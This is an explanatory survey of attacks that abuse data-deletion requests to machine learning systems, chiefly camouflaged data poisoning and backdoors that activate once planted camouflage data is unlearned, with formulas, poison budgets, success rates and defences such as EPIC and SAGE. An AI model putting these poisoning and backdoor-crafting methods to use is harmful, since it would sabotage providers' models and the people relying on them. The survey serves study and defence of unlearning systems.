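# Attacks that exploit data deletion requests to machine learning systems

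## What is machine unlearning, and how can a deletion request be hostile?

Machine unlearning updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Providers usually do this in response to a deletion request, which asks them to remove specific data from their dataset and from the models trained on it. Many of these requests arise from privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but copyright disputes and outdated records also lead to them. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set.

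Most work on unlearning assumes that requesters act in good faith. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that developers often test a new method by deleting training examples picked uniformly at random. Real requesters have reasons for what they pick, and a few may have bad ones. A deletion request is hostile when the requester wants the update itself to affect the model or the provider, for example by activating hidden behaviour or wasting computing time. A hostile request can look the same as an ordinary one. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a language model, which could hurt the model as much as sabotage would, even though the novelists mean no harm.

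### Why the model has to change

Deleting a record from a database removes it, but a trained model has no separate entry for each record. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, and each example slightly changes many of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Machine Unlearning*, call it "relatively meaningless" to remove only the raw record, because the model may have memorised details of it. An outsider can sometimes extract such details, or can run a membership inference attack, which uses the model's answers to work out whether a given record was in the training data. However, models memorise some examples more than others. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), who introduced one of the main unlearning methods in a paper also called *Machine Unlearning*, note that nobody had a good measure of how one training example affects a complex model's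 parameters. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, still describe this as an open problem.

The provider cannot simply subtract the record's contribution from the trained model. Training processes small batches in random order, and each update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced, so an example used early in training influences every later update. Unless the provider saved a copy of the model from before the example was first used, it has no unaffected version to restore.

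The remaining option is to retrain from scratch, training a new model on the retain set alone. Because the deleted record was not used to train the new model, this is as convincing a proof of removal as a provider can offer. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces the resulting standard to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Under this standard, the ideal provider retrains after every request, and an unlearning algorithm tries to reach the same result faster. Retraining takes more compute as the dataset and model grow, and a provider that received one request a day and honoured each separately would train its model 365 times a year. Handling requests in batches reduces the number of retrainings but makes people wait.

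Retraining is the standard for judging whether a model has forgotten data, but meeting that standard does not guarantee safety. The same 2026 paper considers a definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies. It proves that, for some tasks, any method meeting this definition lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data, including data from people who never asked for deletion.

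### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

A provider trains a model A(D) by running a training algorithm A on a dataset D, and is later asked to delete a record x. An unlearning method M is exact if its output on A(D) has the same probability distribution as A(D∖x), a model trained without x. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data end with different parameters, so comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can't show whether M is exact. Retraining from scratch without x is exact by construction. For some models, exact unlearning also takes little compute. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels an input by looking up the most similar stored examples, so the provider only has to delete x from the stored examples.

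Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters, aiming to come close to the result of retraining with less computation. Some methods come with a proof that they do, and others don't. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) calls methods "empirical" if they are supported only by tests, such as checking that membership inference no longer identifies the deleted records.

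An unlearned model can have parameters close to those of a model retrained without the deleted example and still reveal that the example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training example is the only one to use its own input coordinate. The weight on coordinate i is non-zero if example i was in the data and zero if it was not. If an update shrinks this weight to 0.001, the parameters are very near those of a retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was there.

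Certified unlearning closes this gap with a proven bound on how far the output distribution can differ from that of retraining. In Guo and colleagues' version, M gives (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x in it and every set T of possible models, both of these hold:

P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖x) ∈ T] + δ

P[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] + δ

For any property a model might have, the probability that the unlearned model has it is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.0001 and a retrained model has the property 20% of the time, the unlearned model must have it between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time, so an observer learns very little from seeing the property. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

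The inequality is modeled on differential privacy, an older guarantee that a trained model's distribution barely changes when any one record is added or left out. Guo and colleagues observe that if training already satisfies differential privacy, the provider can certify a removal by doing nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that each record still contributes something under differential privacy and that forgetting requires a contribution of zero. In practice, the loss of accuracy matters at least as much, since most models trained with differential privacy are considerably less accurate than models trained without it.

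Proofs of unlearning also apply to fewer models than the word "certified" suggests. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, most theory of unlearning concerns models with few parameters and convex training objectives, which have a single lowest point. Large neural networks have many parameters and non-convex objectives.

### Three ways to update a model

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The provider divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. Each record is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model. The provider adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each addition, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the record was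 added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed 8 deletions from a dataset of customer purchases 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch. It processed 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses, dropped by 19.45 percentage points, though starting from an already trained model recovered most of the loss. Sharding saves time only while the number of requests stays below about three times the number of shards.

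The influence-function update adjusts the parameters once instead of retraining the model. Deleting a record slightly changes the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and so shifts the parameters that minimise it. Guo and colleagues estimate the new minimum from the trained parameters w with one Newton step, w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ. Here Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, meaning its pull on the parameters, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the loss on the retain set curves around w. For least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the new minimum. For logistic regression it lands slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal the deleted record, so the provider adds a random term to the loss during the original training to mask it. Inverting H takes on the order of d³ operations for d parameters,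 which is feasible for a linear model but not for a large network. Errors also accumulate, and after T deletions the worst-case bound on the error is T times as large. A provider that wants to keep its certificate must eventually retrain, and an attacker benefits from making that happen sooner.

Gradient ascent is the crudest of these methods and a common starting point for language models. Ordinary training repeatedly changes the parameters so as to lower the loss on the training data. Gradient ascent runs the procedure backwards on the forget set, raising the loss there so that the model predicts that text worse. A frequent variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the harm. As *SIMU* (2025) writes it, the provider minimises

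−E_forget[ℓ(y | x; θ)] + E_retain[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

where ℓ is the loss on output y given input x, θ the parameters, and E an average over the named set. Used alone, ascent has no natural stopping point, because a prediction can always get worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) documents the consequence: the model's usefulness quickly fell to zero, the quality of forgetting rose briefly and then fell too, and the model produced gibberish. The authors of *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) blame the fact that ascent reverses pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They train the model to memorise the forget set more strongly, by ordinary descent, and then extrapolate in the opposite direction. None of this comes with a certificate of the kind defined above.

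### What an attacker can choose

Several of the attacks start long before any deletion, with data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides poisoning into untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy, and targeted ones, which cause errors on particular inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a chosen label. The trained model assigns that label whenever the trigger appears but classifies clean images correctly, so ordinary testing misses the problem. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

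Liu and colleagues call an attack "preconditioned" if the attacker planted data before training and "direct" if the attacker acts only when submitting the deletion request. A preconditioned attack requires planning ahead and a way to add data to the training set. Adding data is easy when the provider trains on user uploads or scraped web pages, and it lets the attacker write the records that will later be deleted.

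The requester also chooses which data to name, whether real training records, altered copies of them, or invented records that the model never trained on. Liu and colleagues tie this choice to timing. In their scheme, direct attacks submit data from outside the training set, so a provider can catch them by comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the submitted data with those of the stored data. Preconditioned attacks pass that check because the planted records are in the training set. The scheme leaves out a case that Cianfarani and Cohen study, in which requesters plant nothing and ask only for the deletion of genuine records, chosen so that removing them hurts the model most. Checks of authenticity cannot catch these requests.

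Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, the training and unlearning algorithms, and the data. A grey-box attacker knows some of these, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. The difference matters when judging an experiment. Cianfarani and Cohen's requesters can see the full state of the model after every update, which suits a worst-case analysis but gives them far more knowledge than an attacker using a commercial service through a chat window would have. Some requesters are also adaptive, meaning they choose each deletion after seeing what the provider has published so far.

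The attacks pursue four aims:

- Hidden behaviour. The attacker plants poison together with camouflage samples, which cancel the poison's effect, and later has the camouflage deleted.
- Cost. A slowdown attack raises the computing cost of unlearning, for example by using up the error allowance of a certified method so that the provider has to retrain early.
- Damage. The request causes over-unlearning, a loss of knowledge that the model should have kept, or removes records on which its accuracy depends.
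- A broken guarantee. The attacker makes a proven promise about forgetting false, typically by choosing requests in a way that the proof did not allow for.

Liu and colleagues list one more goal, extracting private information by comparing the model before and after an update. Anyone who can query both versions can try this, whether or not they sent a deletion request.

### Who unlearns on request today

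Attacks on unlearning require a provider that unlearns on request, and the large providers do not appear to do this for their model weights. Cianfarani and Cohen judge current methods not yet suitable for large-scale deployment and write that individuals "may one day" be able to request deletion from weights. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams delete the source data wherever it is stored, exclude the person from future training, and leave existing models alone. They do so because unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to rely on for compliance. She adds that no enforcement case has tested this position.

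The providers' own pages fit her account. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, after a case-by-case review and proof of identity, but mentions no change to the model's weights. Anthropic states that a deleted chat will not be used to train future models but stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that suppressing an answer differs from unlearning, since the information remains in the parameters.

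Houghton's *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (2026) reports that some AI firms assure musicians they can take songs out of a model later. It quotes the campaigner Chris Castle, who warns that such a contractual promise does not prove an existing model has forgotten anything. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study that supports his caution. Models that seemed to have forgotten information under standard tests could still reveal it when researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests.

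Current practice protects providers from some attacks but not others. Slowdown attacks and requests crafted to make gradient ascent overshoot can't work if the provider doesn't run an unlearning algorithm. But attacks that rely on correct deletion can still succeed. If a provider removes an attacker's camouflage samples from the dataset and keeps the poison, the next model trained on that dataset is the one the attacker wanted, though the attack takes effect with the next release instead of the next update.

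No hostile deletion request against a deployed model has come to light. A news search in early December 2026 returned only unrelated incidents. One search is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, and an attack through planted data would be hard to spot from outside because the request that completes it is a valid request to delete real records.

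## How can deleting data switch on a hidden attack?

An attacker can plant two groups of data in a training set, one that teaches the model a particular mistake and one that cancels the first group's effect. The model behaves normally while the training set holds both groups. If the attacker then asks the provider to delete the cancelling group, the model starts making the mistake. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack and called it camouflaged data poisoning. Its version makes the model misclassify one chosen image, and backdoor versions came later.

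### The four steps

Di and colleagues imagine a social media platform that uses a classifier to sort posted images into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker wants a damaging picture of a politician to pass as safe, but only shortly before an election. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker adds a poison set P and a camouflage set C to the platform's clean training data, D_clean.
2. The provider trains on D_clean + P + C. The model still labels the politician's picture correctly, and its overall accuracy is normal.
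3. At the chosen time, the attacker asks the provider to delete C.
4. The provider retrains from scratch on D_clean + P. The new model labels the picture as safe.

Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the provider trains and deploys the model, so the attacker has little control over the timing. Camouflage lets the attacker choose when the attack starts by sending a deletion request after the provider has finished its usual checks.

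Both sets are small and clean-label. The attacker changes each pixel value in ordinary images by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person checking the images would still give them their original labels.

### The simplest case: a point and its flipped copy

The cancellation is easiest to see in a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Its output f(x; θ) is a score for input x under parameters θ, and a positive score means +1. Suppose the provider trains it with a linear loss, ℓ = −y·f(x; θ), which falls as the score moves towards the side of the true label y. For every poison point (x_i, y_i), the attacker adds a camouflage copy (x_i, −y_i), the same image with the opposite label. Together the two points add this to the total training loss:

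−y_i·f(x_i; θ) + y_i·f(x_i; θ) = 0

If the score is 0.3 and the poison's label is +1, the poison adds −0.3 to the loss and the copy adds +0.3. The two terms sum to zero for every θ, so their combined gradient is also zero and the pair has no effect on the parameters during training. The total loss over D_clean + P + C therefore equals the total loss over D_clean alone, and training on either dataset is equivalent.

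Deleting the copies leaves a different total:

Σ_{D_clean} ℓ − Σ_P y_i·f(x_i; θ)

The second sum is the poison's contribution, which now has nothing to offset it. The attacker hasn't touched the poison since planting it.

Few real classifiers use a linear loss, but the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y·f(x; θ)}, is close to one. As long as the score f stays between −1 and 1, the losses of a point and its copy with the opposite label add up to (1 − f) + (1 + f) = 2, a constant, so the pair has no effect on training. Outside that range, their effects no longer cancel. For example, if the score is 1.5 and the poison's label is +1, the poison's loss is 0 and the copy's is 2.5, so training on the pair pushes the score back down.

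Di and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses of label flipping. It works only with two labels, and a human checker could notice that the copies are mislabeled. A provider could also defeat it by removing every image that appears under both labels.

### Crafting the two sets for a neural network

For general losses and any number of labels, Di and colleagues pose two optimisation problems. Let x_t be the target image, y_t its true label and y_a the label the attacker wants. The attacker adds a small change Δ_i to each poison image and looks for changes that solve the first problem:

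minimise over Δ: ℓ(f(x_t; θ(Δ)), y_a)
where θ(Δ) minimises the average training loss on D_clean + P

Each camouflage image likewise gets a small change, and these changes solve the second problem while the poison stays fixed:

minimise over Δ: ℓ(f(x_t; θ(Δ)), y_t)
where θ(Δ) minimises the average training loss on D_clean + P + C

These problems are bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. The attacker chooses the images in the outer problem, and the provider trains the model in the inner one. Solving a bilevel problem directly is impractical for a deep network, because the attacker would have to work out how each candidate set of images affects the whole training run.

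Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, had already found a cheaper route for the poison. An attacker free to mislabel data could simply insert the target image under the label y_a, and training would learn the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker cannot do that but can build correctly labelled images that pull the parameters in the same direction. The method, called gradient matching, minimises

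φ(Δ, θ) = 1 − ⟨g_t, g_P⟩ / (‖g_t‖·‖g_P‖)

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on the target image under the label y_a, and g_P is the sum of the gradients of the poison images under their own labels. The value is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. If they point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the poison also lowers the loss on the wrong answer for the target.

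Ideally the gradients would align at every θ that training passes through. No attacker can arrange that, so Geiping and colleagues optimise the images against a single model trained on clean data and hope that the alignment carries over. They prove that it is enough for the gradients to stay aligned and the training steps to be small. In their test with ResNet-18, a common image network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was consistently negative during training on clean data.

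Di and colleagues use the same method to make the camouflage images, with two changes. They replace the attacker's label y_a with the correct label y_t, and they match gradients on a model trained on D_clean + P, because the camouflage has to counteract a mistake that the model has already learned from the poison set P. In one trial, the attacker wanted the model to classify a picture of a deer as a bird. The poison images were birds and the camouflage images were deer, all correctly labelled. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each set took about an hour and a half to make with code that had not been optimized for speed.

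### What the experiments found

Di and colleagues report two success rates. Poisoning succeeds if the model trained on D_clean + P gives the target the attacker's label. Camouflaging succeeds if the model trained on D_clean + P + C gives the target the correct label, and its rate is calculated only over trials in which poisoning worked. The whole attack requires both to succeed, so its success rate is the product of the two.

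The first experiments used a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, trained with the hinge loss. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, merged into two groups, animals and machines. The poison was 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set. When pixel values could change by at most 8, poisoning succeeded in 70% of trials. Label-flipped camouflage of the same size then worked 71.5% of the time, and gradient-matched camouflage of twice the size worked every time. When the limit was raised to 16, poisoning succeeded in every trial, but the success rate of camouflage fell to 40% with label flipping and 70% with gradient matching. Accuracy on other images stayed near 81.6% throughout.

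The neural network experiments used all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 0.6% poison and 0.6% camouflage (about 300 images each), and changed pixel values by at most 16. Each architecture had five trials. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates.

| Network | Poisoning succeeded | Camouflaging succeeded, where poisoning had | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 4 of 5 |
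| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 1 of 5 |

The complete attack worked in 14 of 30 trials across the six networks. Camouflage was the less reliable of the attack's two parts, especially for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. The paper's main text lists ResNet-34 among the networks with at least 70% camouflaging success, but the detailed results give 50%. When camouflage fails, the model misclassifies the target from the start, so the attacker can't choose when the attack takes effect.

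In a further test on ResNet-18 with 1% poison and six trials per setting, camouflaging succeeded 80% of the time when the camouflage set was as large as the poison set and 40% when it was half as large. Using part of the budget for camouflage did little to weaken the attack, because 2% poison with no camouflage succeeded no more often than 1% poison did.

Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, were harder to attack. They have only about 9,000 training images each, and the attack altered about 13% of them, half as poison and half as camouflage. Poisoning succeeded in 25% to 50% of trials, and camouflaging succeeded in 50% to 100% of those. On Imagenette, the complete attack worked in about a quarter of trials against VGG-16 and a fifth against ResNet-18. Overall accuracy also shifted by as much as 7 percentage points, which a provider might notice.

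Attacking several images at once was harder still. With the same budget spread over ten targets, the poisoning rate fell to 21% and the camouflaging rate to 15%.

All these rates come from very few trials, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would. Some of the differences between them are probably noise. For ResNet-18 with 1% poison, 1% camouflage and a pixel limit of 16, one set of runs gives a camouflaging rate of 80% and another gives 20%. The two sets used different random seeds, and perhaps different numbers of attempts at crafting the images.

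### Can the attacker keep trying?

Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a credible threat, because the attacker can test the attack before planting anything by crafting the images, training a model locally and deleting the camouflage. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. But in the experiments, each new random seed also picked a new target image and a new target label. An attacker who wants one specific picture misclassified can redraw the starting images and the random changes, but not the target. If the 20% meant that the attack always works on a fifth of targets and never works on the rest, all ten attempts on one of the remaining targets would fail.

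The success of poisoning seems to depend partly on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient-matching poison without camouflage against 100 images of planes, trying to make a model mislabel each image as each of the nine other classes. They ran eight trials for each of the 900 combinations. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it worked every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. Images that a clean model classified confidently throughout training were the hardest to attack. Retrying therefore helps most when the attacker would accept any of several images or any wrong label. An attacker with a single hard target might fail repeatedly, though offline testing would reveal this in advance.

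Offline tests are also only as reliable as the attacker's copy of the provider's training process. A set of images that works on the attacker's model can fail on the provider's.

### Why faithful unlearning completes the attack

Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the deleted data. Here, that result is the model trained on D_clean + P, which the attacker designed to fail on the target. Di and colleagues retrained from scratch for nearly all their deletions, so their success rates are already for attacks against exact unlearning.

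A certificate would not help either, because it limits how far the updated model can depart from the retrained one. Suppose a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 covers the deletion of the whole camouflage set, and a retrained model would misclassify the target 80% of the time. By the definition of certified removal, the updated model must then misclassify the target at least (0.8 − 0.0001) / e^0.1 of the time, so the attacker is guaranteed a success rate of at least about 72%.

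Audits cannot catch the problem because they only confirm that the camouflage has been removed from the model. The problem is in the remaining data, which no one asked the provider to examine.

SISA might make the attack harder, though Di and colleagues did not test it. To win the vote, the attacker would need to make enough of the separately trained models give the wrong answer, and the poison and camouflage might land in different shards. But this protection would come from training in shards, and exact deletion still switches on an attack that survives that training.

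### When the update is imperfect

An approximate update may not reproduce the retrained model closely enough to activate the poison. Di and colleagues conjecture that their attack works against any effective approximate method, because all such methods imitate retraining. They tested one, Amnesiac Unlearning, which stores the parameter change caused by each training batch. To delete data, it subtracts the changes caused by every batch that contained any of that data, then trains briefly on the remaining data. In each of two settings, poisoning succeeded in two of five trials, and camouflaging succeeded in both of those trials.

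The update also reduced accuracy to about 76%, compared with 91.3% for the clean model. The loss may be this large because the update subtracts every batch that contains a camouflage image. If a batch holds 100 images, as in the other CIFAR-10 experiments, and 1% of all images are camouflage, that is about 63% of batches. Subtracting them discards much of the training, including some of what the model learned from the poison. The test shows that an approximate update can activate the attack, but a provider would be unlikely to keep a model that had lost 15 points of accuracy.

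Approximate unlearning methods may leave the camouflage working. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) planted gradient-matching poison in 1.5% of CIFAR-10 and tested eight approximate methods for removing it, giving each about a tenth of the original training compute. None matched retraining on both poison removal and accuracy. The paper's proposed explanation is that poison moves the parameters much further than ordinary data does, and in directions that further training on clean data barely affects.

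Camouflage is made by the same procedure as the poison, so it might be just as hard to remove. If so, the provider would fail to honour the deletion request but would accidentally keep the attack dormant. This remains an inference, because Pawelczyk and colleagues tested deleting the poison, not the camouflage that counteracts it.

Unlearning by gradient ascent could push the target towards a wrong answer more strongly than retraining would. The attacker built the camouflage so that lowering the loss on it also lowers the loss on the target's correct label. Ascent raises the loss on the camouflage and, where the two gradients still align, on the correct label too. Results from Pawelczyk and colleagues give some reason to expect ascent to affect the target, since it weakened targeted poison in an image classifier, although it failed to do so in the language model GPT-2.

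A provider cannot rely on a poor update to keep the attack inactive, because the next model it trains from scratch will learn from the poison without the camouflage.

### What the attacker needs

Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the provider's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained model, for instance by training a copy on the same data, so the attack is not black-box. The attack sometimes worked when they crafted the images on one architecture and attacked another, but they ran only three trials per pair of networks.

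There is better evidence on how well the poison alone transfers between models. In 100 benchmark trials, poison that Geiping and colleagues crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNetV2 and only 8% against VGG-11. Crafting it on six models covering all three types raised the VGG-11 figure to 35%. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design, and the attacker's label became the top prediction in one of five runs. A camouflage attacker needs both the poison and the camouflage to transfer, and whether the camouflage works depends on what the provider's model learned from the poison.

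Later work has loosened these requirements. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) adapts the plant-then-delete idea to graph data such as social networks. It describes earlier camouflaged attacks as needing white-box access, which its own attacker does not have. In *ReVeil* (2025), a backdoor version, the attacker crafts both sets without access to the provider's model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), another backdoor version, the attacker trains substitute models that approximate both the provider's training and its unlearning.

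The attacker must also control enough of the training data. The CIFAR-10 attacks on neural networks altered between 1.2% and 3% of the training set in most settings, which is a lot for an outsider to control in a large collection. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset pointed to. That is less than a hundredth of those CIFAR-10 shares.

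However, the share of the data that an attacker needs may shrink as datasets grow. Geiping and colleagues altered only 0.05% of ImageNet, which has over a million images, and their attack on a ResNet-18 trained on it succeeded 80% of the time. No one has shown the same for camouflage at that scale, and 0.05% is five times the share that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could obtain.

The attacker must also be able to have some planted records deleted while leaving others in place. On a platform with user accounts, this could mean submitting the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts, since a provider that deletes everything a contributor supplied would otherwise remove both.

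### Defences against gradient-matching poison

Stopping the poison stops the attack, even if the camouflage remains. Simple filters that look for unusual images do poorly. Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage images were about as far from the rest of their classes as clean images were, although they showed this for only one successful attack. Geiping and colleagues used differential privacy to reduce poisoning success below 15%, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

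Later defences work much better. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that only about 8% of the poison images caused the attack when the provider trained from scratch. During training, the gradients of these images drift away from those of other images in their class. Their method, EPIC, repeatedly drops images whose gradients become isolated. Across 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets, it cut the average success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%. With the pixel limit of 16 that Di and colleagues mostly used, success fell from 90% to between 0% and 10%, depending on how aggressively EPIC dropped images.

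EPIC may be less reliable elsewhere. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) reports that attacks against EPIC still succeeded 10% to 42% of the time. The paper's method passes every image through a network that rebuilds it from a limited set of learned patterns, which removes the attacker's small changes. This cut the success rate of gradient-matching attacks to 0% and kept accuracy above 91%.

The newest of these defences, Han and colleagues' SAGE, compares each training image with a small set that experts have confirmed to be clean or poisoned. It found at least 480 of 500 poison images in every test of attacks without a trigger, including gradient matching. The attacks' success rate fell to 5% or less, and the provider lost under 2% of its data. But SAGE needs some confirmed poison, which takes close expert inspection to identify. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed over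 86% of clean-label poison images.

Di and colleagues accept that EPIC may work against their attack, but reply that the attack doesn't depend on any particular way of making poison. They also built a version with a different poisoning method, Bullseye Polytope, in which poisoning succeeded in 90% of trials and camouflaging in 67% to 78% of those. They are right that the deletion mechanism would still work without gradient matching, but an attacker needs some poison that gets past the provider's defences, and EPIC also cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 86% to 1%. Yang and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew about EPIC might choose starting images that avoid isolation, and they leave this to future work.

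None of these defences has been evaluated here against poison and camouflage together. A filter that removed the camouflage but missed the poison would trigger the attack before any deletion request. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) that an attacker cannot poison a dataset effectively without leaving statistically detectable traces. It is unclear whether that guarantee helps when the poison has no visible effect until a later deletion. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poison back from an image that the model has already misclassified. This can help the provider clean up, but an attacker who wanted only one image misclassified once may already have succeeded.

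## Can a backdoor stay dormant until its camouflage is deleted?

In Di and colleagues' attack, the attacker must choose one target image before planting anything. A backdoor lets the attacker choose later, because it works on any input that contains the trigger. Camouflage can hide a backdoor during the provider's tests, just as it hid the poison in Di and colleagues' attack. Deleting the camouflage can also revive a backdoor that has faded while the provider kept training on new data.

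In the simplest design, the attacker plants two groups of images that contain the trigger. The poison images have the attacker's target label and train the model to connect the trigger with that label. The camouflage images are correctly labeled and train the model to ignore the trigger. The camouflage rarely suppresses the backdoor completely, and in most of the experiments the trigger still worked on 10% to 30% of inputs before any deletion.

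### Camouflage built with influence functions

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this design against providers that retrain after a deletion. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) strengthens the camouflage and also tests it against approximate unlearning. Its attacker is an ordinary customer who can upload training data, request deletions and query the model. The attacker cannot see the provider's model and so designs the camouflage on a public network pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker also needs data similar to the provider's. In the experiments this was a tenth of the training set itself, which is more than most outsiders would have.

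The attacker adds the trigger to correctly labelled images from outside the target class, then adjusts their pixels using influence functions. These estimate how a small change to one training image z would alter the trained model's loss on another image z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇_θ ℓ(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_x ∇_θ ℓ(z)

Here z is a camouflage image with pixels x, z′ is a poison image, θ is the model's parameters, and H is the Hessian, the same matrix that the influence-function update inverts. The last term gives the effect of each pixel on the camouflage image's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a shift in the trained parameters, and the remaining term converts the shift into a change in the loss on the poison image. The attacker repeatedly moves each pixel in the direction that raises this loss, by at most 2 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A higher loss on the poison image makes the model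 less likely to give the target label when the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not hold for neural networks, and use the estimate only for its direction.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 600 poison images and 200 camouflage images, together 1.6% of the training set, with a small patch as the trigger. The attack success rate was 21.94% before deletion and 100% after the provider retrained without the camouflage. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 93%. Under the same conditions, the attack success rate with Zhang and colleagues' camouflage was 36.71% before deletion and 100% after retraining.

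SISA gave little protection. With five shards, the attack's success rate rose from 17.01% to 99.94%, although the attacker had to plant 3% of the data. Approximate methods also activated the backdoor. PUMA, which estimates the influence of the deleted images and reweights the rest to compensate, raised the success rate to 80.44%. GBU, which raises the loss on the deleted images while lowering it on altered copies, raised it to 83.60%. Both lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

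The backdoor's success rate after deletion depends on the trigger. One clean-label trigger reached only 5.15% on a set of road-sign photographs, and a striped one reached 34.66% on handwritten digits under five-shard SISA. Some settings also needed far more planted data than the 5% limit that Huang and colleagues set themselves, up to 13% for a clean-label trigger against five-shard SISA.

The attacker needs nearly all the camouflage deleted. Retraining after removing half of it gave the attack a success rate of 32.81%, and removing 80% gave 70.59%. Mixing the request with ordinary ones can also weaken the attack. When GBU processed the 200 camouflage images in one batch with 4,800 ordinary images, the success rate was 19.71%, although accuracy fell to 84.51%. PUMA still raised the success rate to 67.13% in the same test.

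Deletion can also revive a backdoor that has faded. In a model that kept training on clean data, the success rate of an ordinary patch backdoor fell below 50% within about 20 epochs (passes through the data). Huang and colleagues let their own backdoor fade to the same level, then deleted the camouflage. Its success rate rose to between 70% and 80%, and took about 80 epochs to fall below 50% again.

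### Noisy copies with correct labels

An attacker may not need a stand-in model or similar data at all. In *ReVeil*, the attacker makes a camouflage image by adding the trigger to an ordinary image, adding random noise and keeping the true label:

m = (x + Δ) + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

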